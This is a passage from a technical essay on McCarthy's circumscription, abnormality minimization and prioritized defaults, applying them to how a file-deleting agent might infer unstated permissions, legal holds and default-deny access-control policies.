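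His alternative is to treat classes and properties as objects in the theory and write the cancellation once for all of them. If a thing belongs to a class whose members ordinarily lack a property, it counts as abnormal with respect to any wider class whose members ordinarily have that property. This axiom does what axiom 4 does, for ostriches, penguins and anything else someone might add.

### How to end up with no birds

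In the worked example, we fixed "bird" and "ostrich", taking as given which animals are birds and which are ostriches. McCarthy considers what happens if these may vary too, using a longer list of axioms that also covers penguins and canaries.

If "bird" may vary but the particular kinds are fixed, we conclude that the only birds are penguins, canaries and ostriches. Every bird is abnormal in aspect 1, so having fewer birds means having fewer abnormalities. Robins and sparrows aren't on the list, so we can decide that they aren't birds without contradicting the axioms.

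If the kinds may vary too, and the facts don't name any particular bird, then we can eliminate all abnormalities by having no birds of any kind. The axioms are all conditional statements about birds, so they are true in a world without birds. We would then conclude that there are no birds, when we wanted to learn which birds fly.

The same thing could happen to the agent. Suppose it knows that it can delete a temporary file unless the file is abnormal, and that locked files are abnormal. If "locked" is fixed, the agent concludes that it can delete every temporary file that isn't locked. If "locked" may vary and the agent hasn't found any particular file to be locked, it concludes that no files are locked, without looking at the disk.

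If we add "Tweety is a canary" and "Joe is an ostrich" and let everything vary, we can conclude that Joe can't fly but not that Tweety can, although McCarthy says we get both results. The result for Joe follows because McCarthy's axioms make every ostrich a bird without exception. But his axiom about canaries has an exception clause, which he added in case someone used "canary" as a gangster would in a 1930s film. So there is a minimal model in which Tweety is an abnormal canary that isn't a bird and doesn't fly. To conclude that Tweety can fly, we must either make canaries birds without exception or rank the abnormalities.

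Even where naming birds works, unwanted conclusions remain. McCarthy notes that if the facts don't include any ostriches, the program would conclude that none exist. He suggests adding a notion of the present situation and letting only the ostriches in it vary. The program could then assume that there is no ostrich in the room without assuming that there are none in the world.

Sometimes we want the disappearance, as with the bridge in the river puzzle. McCarthy suggests that it may be more straightforward to write this into the axioms than to get it as a by-product of what varies. One of his axioms treats being a bird as an exception, stating that a thing is not a bird unless it is abnormal in yet another aspect. His notes at the end of the draft try treating the bridge's existence the same way, with an axiom that an object of a given type does not exist in a given context unless something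 is abnormal. He was not sure how far this could go, and he says elsewhere in the draft that minimizing abnormality doesn't seem to cover many of his 1980 examples, where the aim was to limit a set to the things that must be in it.

### When two defaults conflict

Reiter asked how to represent that Quakers are normally pacifists, that Republicans normally are not, and that Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. In McCarthy's version, a Quaker is a pacifist unless abnormal in aspect 1, and a Republican is not a pacifist unless abnormal in aspect 2.

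Nixon can't be normal in both aspects, because he would then be both a pacifist and not one. If we minimize ab and let "pacifist" vary, there are two kinds of minimal model. In one, Nixon is a pacifist and an abnormal Republican. In the other, he is an abnormal Quaker and not a pacifist. So we can conclude only that he is abnormal in one aspect or the other, and we can't say whether he is a pacifist.

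McCarthy remarks that we would have reached the same conclusion without circumscription, and that the point is only to avoid a contradiction. A system that treats failure to prove a statement as proof of its negation would derive that Nixon is neither a pacifist nor a non-pacifist. But circumscription also rules out a possibility that ordinary logic allows, that Nixon is abnormal in both respects.

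This addition is more troubling in Reiter's other example. People normally live in the same city as their spouse and in the same city as their employer, but A's wife is in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. If we minimize abnormality and let the function that assigns people to cities vary, we can conclude that A lives in Vancouver or Toronto. McCarthy isn't entirely satisfied with this, because knowing that one default has failed makes it more likely that the other has too, and A may live somewhere else. McCarthy suggests using one aspect for both defaults. A is then abnormal in that aspect because he can't live in the same city as both his wife and his employer, and we can't conclude anything about where he lives.

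In the Quaker example, the "or" is probably the right answer, since the facts give no reason to prefer one default over the other. In other cases, one default is clearly preferable by common sense. McCarthy had hoped that a single scheme, which he called the simple abnormality formalism, would work for all common-sense knowledge. In this scheme, one states the general facts using ab, states the facts of the particular case without it, and minimizes ab with every predicate allowed to vary. He then found an example that the scheme seemed unable to handle.

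Things normally don't fly. Birds are exempt from that default, and normally they do fly. Canaries are normally birds, and Tweety is a canary. Anyone would conclude that Tweety flies. But there are two minimal models. In one, Tweety is a normal canary, hence a bird, and flies, which makes him an exception to the default that things don't fly. In the other, he is an abnormal canary that isn't a bird and doesn't fly. Each model has one abnormality, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so circumscription leaves the question open. (This is the version in McCarthy's closing notes. In the main text, canaries normally fly rather than normally being birds, with the same result.)

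Most people would consider the second model wrong, because a bird is an unremarkable exception to "things don't fly", while a canary that isn't a bird needs a special explanation. Formula circumscription can't account for this difference, because it compares sets of abnormalities only by whether one contains the other and doesn't rank any abnormality as worse than another.

### Ranking the exceptions

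Prioritized circumscription adds such a ranking. McCarthy introduces it with two axioms:

- Unless a thing is abnormal in aspect 1, it does not fly.
- Unless a bird is abnormal in aspect 2, it is abnormal in aspect 1.

The second axiom is meant to exempt birds from the first. In ordinary logic, however, it is equivalent to "every bird is abnormal in aspect 1 or in aspect 2", which gives neither aspect priority. Circumscribing ab yields only this same disjunction. This is why McCarthy stated outright that "birds are abnormal in aspect 1" in his longer list of axioms.

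To remove the "or" without rewriting the axioms, he changes how we compare models. Write ab ≤₂ ab′ if everything abnormal in aspect 2 according to ab is also abnormal in aspect 2 according to ab′, and define ≤₁ in the same way for aspect 1. Write =₂ if the two agree on aspect 2, and <₂ if ab ≤₂ ab′ but they don't agree. The combined ordering, with aspect 2 first, is

ab ≤ ab′ if and only if ab <₂ ab′, or ab =₂ ab′ and ab ≤₁ ab′.

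This ordering is called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words in the same way, looking at the second letter only if the first letters are the same. Fewer exceptions in aspect 2 always count as an improvement, however many exceptions this creates in aspect 1. Only when two models tie on aspect 2 do we look at aspect 1. (McCarthy's draft prints ≤₂ instead of <₂ in the first clause. Taken literally, that would make aspect 1 irrelevant, since any two models that tie on aspect 2 would count as equally good. Satoh and Okamoto give a definition that works.)

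With this ordering, no bird is abnormal in aspect 2, so all birds are abnormal in aspect 1, and nothing else is. McCarthy says that the result is "that exactly birds can fly". Strictly, the two axioms imply only that non-birds don't fly. They lift the presumption against flying for birds but don't put anything in its place. Satoh and Okamoto use a slightly different second axiom, "unless a bird is abnormal in aspect 2, it flies", which does imply that birds fly. For a single bird, their axioms have four models:

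| Does the bird fly? | Abnormal in aspect 1 (exception to "things don't fly") | Abnormal in aspect 2 (exception to "birds fly") | Minimal if both aspects count equally | Minimal if aspect 2 comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |

Treating the aspects equally leaves the first two models, so we can't tell whether the bird flies. Giving aspect 2 priority leaves only the first model, in which the bird flies.

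Ostriches now need one axiom instead of two. If we add "ostriches are abnormal in aspect 2", minimization can't remove that abnormality. Minimizing abnormality in aspect 1 then makes ostriches normal in that aspect, so they don't fly. If we want to allow for exceptional ostriches, we can say instead that an ostrich is abnormal in aspect 2 unless it is abnormal in aspect 3. We then have to minimize abnormality in aspect 3 before aspect 2, just as we minimize it in aspect 2 before aspect 1.

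The same method also works for Tweety. If we first minimize abnormal canaries, Tweety is a bird. Nothing requires him to be an abnormal bird, so he flies. This makes him an exception to "things don't fly", which is allowed because avoiding that exception has a lower priority.

Prioritized circumscription also settles Nixon's case, though this is less reassuring. Wan, Xiao and colleagues (2014), in *Computing General First-order Parallel and Prioritized Circumscription*, suppose that Nixon is more likely to be a normal Quaker than a normal Republican, so they minimize abnormal Quakers first. This makes Nixon a pacifist, and reversing the order would make him a non-pacifist. Neither the two defaults nor the facts about Nixon justify the ranking, so it has to come from somewhere else, and whoever supplies it in effect decides whether Nixon is a pacifist.

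The ranking for Tweety and the ostriches has a general justification. In *Compiling Circumscriptive Theories into Logic Programs*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1988) appeal to the familiar principle that more specific information should have higher priority. In their example, birds normally fly, penguins are birds, penguins normally don't fly, and Opus is a penguin. They minimize exceptions to the penguin default before exceptions to the bird default, so Opus doesn't fly. The principle works here because all penguins are birds, but it doesn't rank the defaults in Nixon's case, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other.

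### One ranked minimization as several ordinary ones

McCarthy thought that his new ordering didn't reduce to ordinary formula circumscription. Lifschitz later proved that it does reduce to several formula circumscriptions joined by "and". Wan and colleagues state the result as follows. Suppose we minimize the predicates P₁ first, then P₂, and so on down to Pₖ, while the predicates Z vary throughout. Write Circ(A; P; Z) for the circumscription of P in A with Z varied. Then the prioritized circumscription is equivalent to

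Circ(A; P₁; P₂, …, Pₖ, Z) ∧ Circ(A; P₂; P₃, …, Pₖ, Z) ∧ … ∧ Circ(A; Pₖ; Z).

Each part minimizes one level of the ranking while holding all higher levels fixed and letting all lower levels vary. Minimization may therefore add lower-priority abnormalities to remove a higher-priority one, but never the reverse.

For the bird in the table, the first part minimizes aspect 2 while aspect 1 and "flies" vary. It rules out the three models in which the bird is abnormal in aspect 2, because the bird could be normal in that aspect if it flew and were abnormal in aspect 1. The second part minimizes aspect 1 with aspect 2 fixed. On its own, it would allow the model in which the bird is flightless and normal in aspect 1. Only the model in the first row satisfies both parts.

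The reduction also shows that setting priorities means choosing what varies and what is fixed, which formula circumscription already allows. But a single formula circumscription doesn't let us make different choices at different stages. Wan and colleagues see no general way to replace the whole conjunction with a single ordinary circumscription, although it is possible in special cases.

McCarthy's notes contain an early attempt at minimizing in stages, for a problem from Drew McDermott. The lights in a building normally stay on, but between midnight and one the janitor normally turns them off. McCarthy first minimizes exceptions to the janitor's routine while letting all other abnormalities vary. This gives the right answer, but he was unhappy with it because he didn't want to build an order of minimization into programs. He also didn't want to rewrite the general axiom about lights to mention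 the janitor. Cancellation axioms can require that kind of rewriting, whereas a ranking leaves the axioms unchanged and keeps the extra information outside them.

### Who chooses the policy?

The extra information is what Lifschitz calls a circumscription policy. Gelfond and Lifschitz describe the choice in terms of which predicates we minimize, which of the others vary, and what priorities the minimized ones have. Each version of circumscription requires more of this from its user than the one before it:

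| | 1980 version | Formula circumscription | Prioritized circumscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it minimizes | one predicate | any formula, usually ab applied to aspects | several abnormalities, some before others |
| What the user must supply | the predicate | the formula and a list of the predicates that may vary | the minimized predicates, those that may vary, and a ranking |
| What it can settle | which things have that predicate | also which things have the varied predicates, such as which birds fly | also conflicts between defaults of different rank |
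| What it leaves open | whether named things have any other predicate, if the facts are universal sentences and don't already settle it | many conflicts between defaults, such as those about Nixon and Tweety | conflicts between defaults of equal rank |

Different policies can be reasonable for the same facts. In another of Gelfond and Lifschitz's examples, Tweety and Opus are birds, Opus is abnormal, and nothing is known about a third individual, Joe. They minimize both "abnormal" and "bird" and conclude that Joe is not a bird. They note in a footnote that leaving "bird" fixed would also be reasonable. Joe might then be a bird or not, but if he is one, he flies.

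The policy has to be explicit because the wording of the facts can't supply it. Replacing an axiom with a logically equivalent one doesn't change the result of circumscription. Gelfond and Lifschitz contrast this with logic programming, where the form of a rule affects its meaning. "A bird that is not abnormal flies" and "a bird that does not fly is abnormal" are equivalent in ordinary logic, but as rules in a program, the first leads to the answer that Tweety flies and the second to the answer that he doesn't. With circumscription, a supervisor can therefore rephrase her instructions in any logically equivalent way without changing what follows from them, but she can't use phrasing to indicate which default should take priority.

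McCarthy proposed keeping a separate "policy" database, with entries specifying that the program should circumscribe ab with, say, "flies", "bird", "ostrich" and "penguin" as variables. He thought building the choice of variables into the program would go against the aim of stating knowledge declaratively, as sentences that any program could use. But he called his idea "admittedly somewhat unsatisfactory", partly because anyone who added a new kind of bird would also have to update the list. For priorities, he suggested that axioms might state a partial ordering of the aspects, but he hadn't been able to work this out. He still hoped the prioritized version would prove "the most natural and powerful variant".

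Lifschitz (1987), in *Circumscriptive Theories*, notes that each application of circumscription requires its own policy, which people usually describe informally or in a separate notation. He proposes a formalism that states the policy as axioms in the same knowledge base as the axioms about birds or blocks. The theory can then include some of the reasoning about how to reason. His full 1988 paper recasts several familiar applications in this form.

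Writing the policy down as axioms lets people inspect and revise it, but someone still has to decide what it should be. *Computing Circumscription Revisited* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, 1997) lists finding the right policy for a given domain as the first of two obstacles to using circumscription in practice. The second is reasoning with second-order formulas.

The supervisor who wrote "You may delete the temporary files. Do not touch the archive" did not supply a policy. If she wanted her silence about the email to count as a refusal, she could add one as an axiom, under which the agent minimizes "permitted" and lets "does" vary. Writing "and you may do nothing else" would be simpler and would at first have much the same effect. But if she decided the next day that the agent may email the client after all, this permission would contradict "nothing else", and she would have to withdraw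 the earlier sentence. With the policy, she could just add the permission, and the agent would work out the new minimal models.

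## Does minimizing abnormality forbid unmentioned actions or permit them?

Minimizing abnormality can forbid unmentioned actions or permit them, depending on what the agent assumes is normal. Under the same formula, an agent that assumes actions are normally not permitted will conclude that it may not email the client, and one that assumes they are normally permitted will conclude that it may. McCarthy's papers of 1980 and 1986 contain no examples about permission, so the calculations below are new applications of his definitions, and no cited author has checked them.

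The instruction is still "You may delete the temporary files. Do not touch the archive." It leaves open whether the agent may read the configuration file and whether it may email the client, which gives four models. Minimizing "permitted" selects the model in which the agent may do neither.

### Minimizing "forbidden" instead

Suppose "forbidden" means "not permitted" and the agent minimizes what is forbidden. It has to let "permitted" vary, because otherwise "forbidden" couldn't change either. Touching the archive is forbidden in all four models, and it is the only forbidden action in just one of them. In that model the agent may read the file and send the email, so it concludes that it may do both.

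*An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019) contains a similar inference about traffic, using a logic of default rules instead of circumscription. A driver who knows that driving on a road is permitted, and has no information about whether overtaking is, concludes by default that overtaking is permitted too. The driver withdraws this conclusion on learning that overtaking is not permitted, for example because the road is under construction. The default is plausible for roads, where signs usually mark what drivers may not do, but the agent has no such signs.

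The agent could also minimize permissions and prohibitions together. But every prohibition it removes becomes a permission, so no model improves on another, and all four are minimal. The agent therefore gets no answer about the two actions the description doesn't mention, though it avoids the contradiction it reached when it took both lists to be complete under the closed-world assumption.

This changes if an action can be neither permitted nor forbidden. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) distinguishes weak permission, which an action has if nothing forbids it, from strong permission, which it has only if some norm explicitly permits it. If "permitted" means strongly permitted, minimizing "permitted" and "forbidden" together gives a single minimal model, in which deleting the files is permitted, touching the archive is forbidden,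 and the other two actions are neither.

That accurately describes what the supervisor said, but the agent still has to know which kind of permission it needs before it acts. It can send the email if weak permission is enough, but not if it needs strong permission.

### Two defaults about actions

To use abnormality, someone has to write a default for the agent. There are two obvious candidates:

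- Unless an action is abnormal in aspect 1, it is not permitted.
- Unless an action is abnormal in aspect 2, it is permitted.

By itself, the default "actions are normally not permitted" implies that every permitted action is abnormal in aspect 1. If we minimize ab and let "permitted" vary, the only abnormal action is deleting the temporary files, because the instruction explicitly permits it. Every other action is normal, so the agent may neither read the configuration file nor email the client.

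If the only default is "actions are normally permitted", every forbidden action is abnormal in aspect 2. Only touching the archive has to be abnormal, so the agent may do both of the other actions.

So in the minimal models, the abnormal actions are exactly the permitted ones when the default forbids actions, and exactly the forbidden ones when the default permits them. Minimizing ab gives the same verdicts as minimizing "permitted" in the first case and "forbidden" in the second. Any caution in an agent that minimizes abnormality comes entirely from the default.

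If we adopt both defaults, every action is an exception to at least one of them. A permitted action is an exception to "normally not permitted", and any other action is an exception to "normally permitted". The table shows the fewest exceptions possible for each combination of permissions.

| What the agent may do besides deleting the files | Exceptions to "normally not permitted" | Exceptions to "normally permitted" | Policies that select only this row |
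|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | delete | archive, read, email | minimize "permitted"; use only "normally not permitted"; use both defaults and put that one first |
| read the file | delete, read | archive, email | none of these |
| email the client | delete, email | archive, read | none of these |
| read the file and email the client | delete, read, email | archive | minimize "forbidden"; use only "normally permitted"; use both defaults and put that one first |

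If both defaults have equal priority, all four rows are minimal, because switching rows never removes one exception without adding another. Whether each unmentioned action is permitted is then undecided, as Nixon's pacifism was. The agent learns only that no action is an exception to both defaults, which doesn't help it decide whether to send the email.

If we give "normally not permitted" priority, only the top row is minimal, so the agent may not do either unmentioned action. If we reverse the priority, only the bottom row is minimal.

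The principle that more specific defaults come first doesn't settle which of these two orders to use, because both defaults are about all actions. It does settle the order if we add a narrower default, such as "actions that only read a file are normally permitted". We then minimize exceptions to that default first and exceptions to "actions are normally not permitted" second. The agent may read the configuration file but not email the client, which is probably what the supervisor would want. Circumscription can therefore represent a sensible mixed reading of her silence. But someone has to supply the narrower default, and this one would also let the agent read a file of everyone's salaries.

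### When permission stays fixed

All of these results assume that "permitted" can vary. If the agent keeps "permitted" fixed and uses only the rule "actions are normally not permitted", it can compare two models only if they permit the same actions. Each of the four combinations of permissions then has a minimal model, in which the abnormal actions are exactly the permitted ones, so the agent can no longer conclude that the email is not permitted.

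McCarthy says "flies" must vary in his example because the axioms are meant to describe what flies. He fixes "bird" because, in the situations he has in mind, we decide what is a bird before we decide what flies.

"Permitted" could resemble either of these. If the default is meant to work out what the agent may do, "permitted" should vary. But whether the supervisor minds an email to the client may be settled before the agent starts reasoning, just as whether Tweety is a bird is. In that case the agent can't make the email unwelcome by preferring models with fewer exceptions, and keeping "permitted" fixed correctly leaves the question open. Letting it vary makes more sense if the default is a rule that binds the agent whatever the supervisor thinks.

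### Steps that the task needs

If the agent has to read the configuration file to find the temporary files, default-deny needs the rule "permission for an action extends to what it requires". The rule works with abnormality as it did with "permitted". Minimizing exceptions to "actions are normally not permitted" now leaves two exceptions, deleting the files and reading the configuration file. The agent may do both, but still may not email the client.

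This works because the agent already knows that deleting the files requires reading the configuration file. If it doesn't know, the result depends on whether "requires" can vary. If it can, the agent can avoid an exception by supposing that deleting requires no other steps. It then concludes, without checking, that it doesn't need the configuration file and isn't allowed to read it. If "requires" is fixed, the agent concludes that it may read the file if and only if deleting requires this, either directly or through some other step. This is more useful because the agent then knows what it has to find out.

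The rule also fails if the task needs something forbidden. Suppose the temporary files turn out to be inside the archive. Permission to delete them then extends to touching the archive, which the instruction forbids, so the sentences have no model at all. To avoid the contradiction, we can turn the rule into another default:

- Unless an action and a step it requires are abnormal in aspect 3, permission for the action extends to the step.

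Deleting the files and touching the archive are now an abnormal pair, and touching the archive is still forbidden. This result is accurate, since the agent has permission for the task but no permitted way to carry it out.

But weakening the rule makes it unclear again whether the agent may read the configuration file. Permitting the read is an exception to "actions are normally not permitted", and forbidding it is an exception to the default about required steps. Neither set of exceptions contains the other, so if the two defaults have equal priority, some minimal models permit the read and others forbid it. To get the permission back, we have to minimize exceptions about required steps first. Here the principle of specificity does support the ranking, because the steps that a permitted action requires are a subclass of actions in general.

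The default also helps with the colleague's password, which the strict rule let the agent use if it couldn't delete the files any other way. We can now add an axiom that using someone else's password is always abnormal in aspect 3. But whoever writes the axiom has to think of passwords first, and no one can list in advance every required step that a supervisor would object to.

### "You may email or message the client"

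Suppose the supervisor adds this sentence, and we translate it as "emailing the client is permitted or messaging her is permitted". Minimizing "permitted" then gives two minimal models with one permission each, as it did for the colleague who forgot whether the supervisor had agreed to an email or a phone call. The agent can't prove either permission, and it concludes that it isn't permitted to do both. If it acts only on permissions it can prove, it won't contact the client, even though the supervisor has just said it may.

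The agent was right to be unsure about what the colleague said. Here the supervisor is offering a choice, which the translation does not preserve.

The unwanted "not both" is a known effect of minimization. *On the Complexity of Theory Curbing* (Eiter and Gottlob, 2000) illustrates it with a man who has a hammer or a nail, or both, and who will hang a painting if he has both. In the minimal models he has only one, so we conclude that he doesn't hang the painting. Keeping "hangs the painting" fixed doesn't help, since it adds models in which he hangs it with only a hammer or only a nail.

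Their solution, called curbing, is to accept some larger models too. For any set of models already accepted, it adds the smallest models that include everything true in any of them. This adds the model in which the man has both and hangs the painting. For the agent, it adds the model in which emailing and messaging are both permitted. Reading the configuration file is still denied, because it isn't permitted in any accepted model. The agent no longer concludes that doing both is forbidden, but the two original models remain, so it still can't prove that either is permitted.

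Philosophers and linguists call the missing inference free choice permission. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whom Governatori and Rotolo quote, observed that if you tell someone "you may work or relax", you normally mean that they may work and that they may relax. Writing P for "it is permitted that" and ∨ for "or", the usual formula is

P(p ∨ q) → (P(p) ∧ P(q)).

Schulz's *You may read it now or later* shows that giving the agent this formula as an axiom has absurd consequences if "you may" means "it is not the case that you must not". "You must do p" would then imply "you must do p and q" for any q. An agent that must back up the files would have to back up the files and email the client.

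Another problem arises if permission also extends to whatever logically follows from a permitted action. If the agent deletes the files, it follows that it deletes the files or emails the client. Permission to delete the files would therefore include permission to "delete the files or email the client". The free-choice axiom then implies that the agent may email the client. The same argument permits any other action, including touching the archive. Governatori and Rotolo call this the permission explosion problem. The rule about required steps doesn't cause it as long as "requires" relates particular actions, such as deleting the files and reading the configuration file. If a designer wrote the rule so broadly that it covered logical consequences, combining it with free choice would leave default-deny unable to forbid anything.

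Governatori and Rotolo propose a guarded version of free choice. If someone has strong permission for "p or q" and p is forbidden, they have strong permission for q. If neither p nor q is forbidden, they have strong permission for each. The guard adds nothing if "permitted" just means "not forbidden", because checking that p and q are not forbidden would already establish that they are permitted. So the agent can use this version only if it treats strong permission and prohibition as separate predicates.

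Even then, the minimization needs an order of priority. If we minimize strong permissions and prohibitions equally, one minimal model forbids emailing, because adding that prohibition removes the need for a strong permission. If we minimize prohibitions first, only touching the archive is forbidden, and the agent gets strong permission to email and to message the client. If we then minimize strong permissions, the agent gets none for reading the configuration file.

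Permission to do either of two actions does not necessarily include permission to do both. Schulz notes that someone who hears "You may take an apple or a pear" concludes that they may take either, but not both at the same time. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa, in *Contextual Permission*, distinguish permitting an action in isolation from permitting it in combination with others. For the agent, we can treat "email and message the client" as a separate action and translate the supervisor's "or" as permission for each of the two simple actions. Minimizing "permitted" then lets the agent do either but not both. But it also rules out "delete the files and email the client", since nobody has explicitly permitted that combination. We would need another rule stating which permissions the agent may use together.

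Schulz also explains free choice in a way that keeps the ordinary logical meaning of "or". The hearer minimizes what the speaker knows, instead of what is permitted. The supervisor said only that emailing or messaging is permitted, so the hearer assumes that she knows no more than this requires. In particular, she hasn't ruled out that emailing is permitted, or that messaging is. The hearer also assumes that she is competent, meaning that she knows what is permitted. If emailing were not permitted, she would know this and would have ruled it out. So emailing is permitted, and by the same reasoning so is messaging.

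This reasoning leads to a contradiction if the hearer also infers that the supervisor hasn't ruled out that emailing is *not* permitted, because full competence then implies that it isn't. To avoid this, Schulz considers weakening either the assumption of competence or the ordering that determines which speakers know less. The published version of her account, *A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission* (2005), also rests on the speaker's competence and cooperation.

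This account explains the difference between the supervisor and the colleague. The colleague forgot what the supervisor had agreed to, so he isn't competent in the relevant sense, and his "or" gives the agent no choice. Asher and Bonevac (2005), in *Free choice permission is strong permission*, similarly observe that free-choice inferences are defeasible, meaning that further information can cancel them, and build this into the meaning of permission with a non-monotonic logic.

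The agent therefore gets no usable permission from the "or" if it minimizes permissions, and two usable permissions if it minimizes the supervisor's knowledge. The second result is clearly better here, but it depends on a theory of why people say what they say, which McCarthy's formula doesn't include.

### Assuming away a legal hold

In these examples, minimization was sometimes too strict about what the agent may do. It can be too lenient about facts. Suppose some of the files might be under legal hold, meaning that the company has to preserve them for a court case or an investigation. The agent has two axioms:

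- Unless a file is abnormal, deleting it is harmless.
- Files under legal hold are abnormal.

The agent minimizes "abnormal" and lets "harmless" and "under legal hold" vary. If it has no information that any particular file is under legal hold, it can eliminate every abnormality by assuming that none are. It therefore concludes that no file is under legal hold and that deleting any file is harmless.

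The agent made the same mistake in assuming that no files were locked, but the consequences here are worse. If it tries to delete a locked file, the deletion fails and the agent finds out. Deleting a file under legal hold may succeed, and then nobody discovers the mistake until someone asks for the file.

Fixing "under legal hold" prevents this. The minimal models then include some in which a particular file is under hold and some in which it isn't, and a file is abnormal exactly when it is under hold. The agent can conclude that deleting a file is harmless if the file is not under hold, but not that deleting this particular file is harmless. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) describes a legal reasoning program that also deliberately keeps both cases open. When it is unclear whether the documents proving that someone has a large family are valid, the program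 reasons through both scenarios instead of treating the missing information as false.

An agent with default-deny can also run into the problem. Suppose the supervisor writes, "You may delete any temporary file that is not under legal hold." The agent minimizes "permitted" and again lets "under legal hold" vary. Supposing that a file is under hold eliminates a permission, so the agent concludes that every temporary file is under legal hold and that it may delete none of them.

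Minimizing exceptions makes the agent assume that no files are under legal hold, while minimizing permissions makes it assume that some are, in both cases without any evidence about the files. The solution is to keep the legal-hold predicate fixed during minimization, at least until the agent has better information. If the legal department supplies a complete list of the files under hold, the agent can safely assume that no others are.

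### A train that may be coming

A careful person would conclude that a file which may be under legal hold is not safe to delete. The agent can't derive this, even with "under legal hold" fixed. It merely fails to derive that deleting the file is harmless. McCarthy discusses a similar problem in an addendum to his 1980 paper, where he compares circumscription with other non-monotonic systems. He wants to express the rule that if a train may be on the tracks, it is unsafe to cross them.

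We want to conclude that crossing the tracks is unsafe without concluding that there is a train. Suppose you want to catch a train from a station on the other side. If a train might be coming, you should use the bridge instead. But if you concluded that a train was there, you would think you were too late and give up. Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle's system has a symbol for "is possible", so it can express the rule more or less directly.

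McCarthy admits that circumscription "doesn't deal with possibility directly". He suggests one would have to circumscribe "safe to cross", but that this might not be completely satisfactory. He doesn't carry out the calculation, but a simple version shows why it might not be.

Suppose the only axiom is that crossing is safe if there is no train on the tracks. If we minimize "safe" and let the presence of a train vary, we can make crossing unsafe only by putting a train on the tracks. We therefore conclude that there is a train, which McCarthy wanted to avoid. If we instead fix the presence of a train, there are two minimal models, one with a train and an unsafe crossing and the other with no train and a safe crossing, so we can't conclude that crossing is unsafe. Neither policy gives the answer we want, that crossing is unsafe although there may be no train.

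McCarthy also suggests expressing possibility by quantifying over predicates. Roughly, crossing is unsafe if some choice of which things are on the tracks includes a train and satisfies all the axioms about what is on them. We can apply the same test to the files. Suppose the agent knows only that file g is under legal hold, and wonders about file f. The choice "f and g are under hold" is consistent with everything the agent knows, so f may be under hold and is unsafe to delete. If the legal department then confirms that f is not under hold, no choice that includes f fits the facts, and this argument against deleting f no longer works.

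This captures the careful person's reasoning, and like circumscription it is non-monotonic. But here the agent stops if f is under hold in any model, even one far from minimal, which it would discard if it were minimizing exceptions.

Logic programming has a simpler way to separate missing evidence from negative evidence, with two kinds of negation. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added classical negation, which asserts that something is false, to the older negation as failure, which applies when a program can't prove that something is true. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) illustrates the difference with a bus at a railway crossing. With classical negation, the bus may cross only if there is proof that no train is approaching, for example from sensors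 along the track. With negation as failure, it may cross whenever there is no proof that a train is approaching, even if the sensors are broken.

*On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) uses both kinds of negation in three rules for crossing a railway track. You cross if there is evidence that the track is clear, wait if there is evidence of an oncoming train, and listen if there is neither. Under corresponding rules, the agent would delete a file if the legal department has cleared it, keep it if it is under hold, and otherwise look it up.

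## Has circumscription been used to write default-deny rules, and can the answers be computed?

Researchers have used circumscription to write default-deny rules for access control, the part of a computer system that decides who may do what with which files. The examples are small and come from papers mainly about how hard such rules are to compute with. At least one authorization language in large-scale use has a simpler rule, which we can treat as a special case of prioritized circumscription and which a computer can apply very quickly. In general, though, determining what is true in all minimal models can take impractically long, and for some kinds of rules no program can do it.

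### Open and closed policies

In access control, a specification is silent about a request when no authorization covers it. *Defeasible Inclusions in Low-Complexity DLs* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2011) distinguishes open policies, which permit such requests, from closed policies, which deny them. These are the default-permit and default-deny readings.

Bonatti, Lutz and Wolter (2009), in *The Complexity of Circumscription in Description Logic*, add that people often write policies in stages, starting with broad authorizations for large classes of people and files, then adding exceptions for smaller classes. With circumscription, the broad rule can be a default, so nobody has to rewrite it to add an exception.

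Both papers use description logics (the "DLs" of the first title). These are restricted versions of first-order logic for describing classes, such as "staff", and relations between two things, such as "has access to". The restrictions usually ensure that a program can always work out whether a conclusion follows, but adding circumscription can remove this guarantee.

### Who may read the project files?

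In the 2011 paper's example, users normally can't read project files, staff can, and blacklisted staff get no access at all. In plain words, the axioms are:

- All staff are users, and everyone on the blacklist is staff.
- A user request is a request by a user to read a project file. A staff request is a request by a staff member to read one.
- The decision on a user request is normally "deny".
- The decision on a staff request is normally "grant".
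- The decision on any request by a blacklisted person is "deny".
- No request gets both decisions.

The two axioms with "normally" are the defaults. Each contains a hidden abnormality predicate, and circumscription minimizes both predicates while letting the decisions vary. For now, we hold fixed who is a user, who is staff and who is blacklisted.

| Who asks to read the file | Granting is an exception to | Denying is an exception to | Decision if the staff default comes first |
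|---|---|---|---|
| a user who is not staff | the user default | nothing | deny |
| a staff member who is not blacklisted | the user default | the staff default | grant |
| a blacklisted staff member | (the axioms rule this out) | the staff default | deny |

Only the second row needs a ranking. The 2009 paper has a similar policy about confidential files, and Bonatti and colleagues first minimize its two abnormality predicates with equal priority. A staff member is then abnormal either way, as a user if they have access and as a staff member if they don't. Neither outcome is preferred, so the policy doesn't determine whether staff have access.

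Defaults are ranked by specificity. One default takes priority over another if ordinary logic shows that every case of the first is a case of the second, but not the reverse. For example, all staff are users, so every staff request is a user request, and the staff default takes priority. A program can derive the ranking from the axioms, so nobody has to supply it. Both papers also allow the ranking to be partial, as McCarthy had hoped.

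This depends on defining the two kinds of request in both directions, so that any request by a staff member to read a project file counts as a staff request. Bonatti, Faella and Sauro define them this way in *On the Complexity of EL with Defeasible Inclusions*. The longer 2011 article gives only one direction, which doesn't imply that staff requests are user requests, so the ranking disappears.

### Is John on the blacklist?

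Suppose John is on the staff and we don't know whether he is blacklisted. Using a simplified version of the policy, Bonatti and colleagues show that the answer depends on whether the classes may vary.

If they may, John gets access. The staff default has priority, and avoiding an exception to it requires assuming that John isn't blacklisted. The program also derives that nobody is blacklisted and that John is the only staff member, because any other staff member would be an exception to one of the two defaults.

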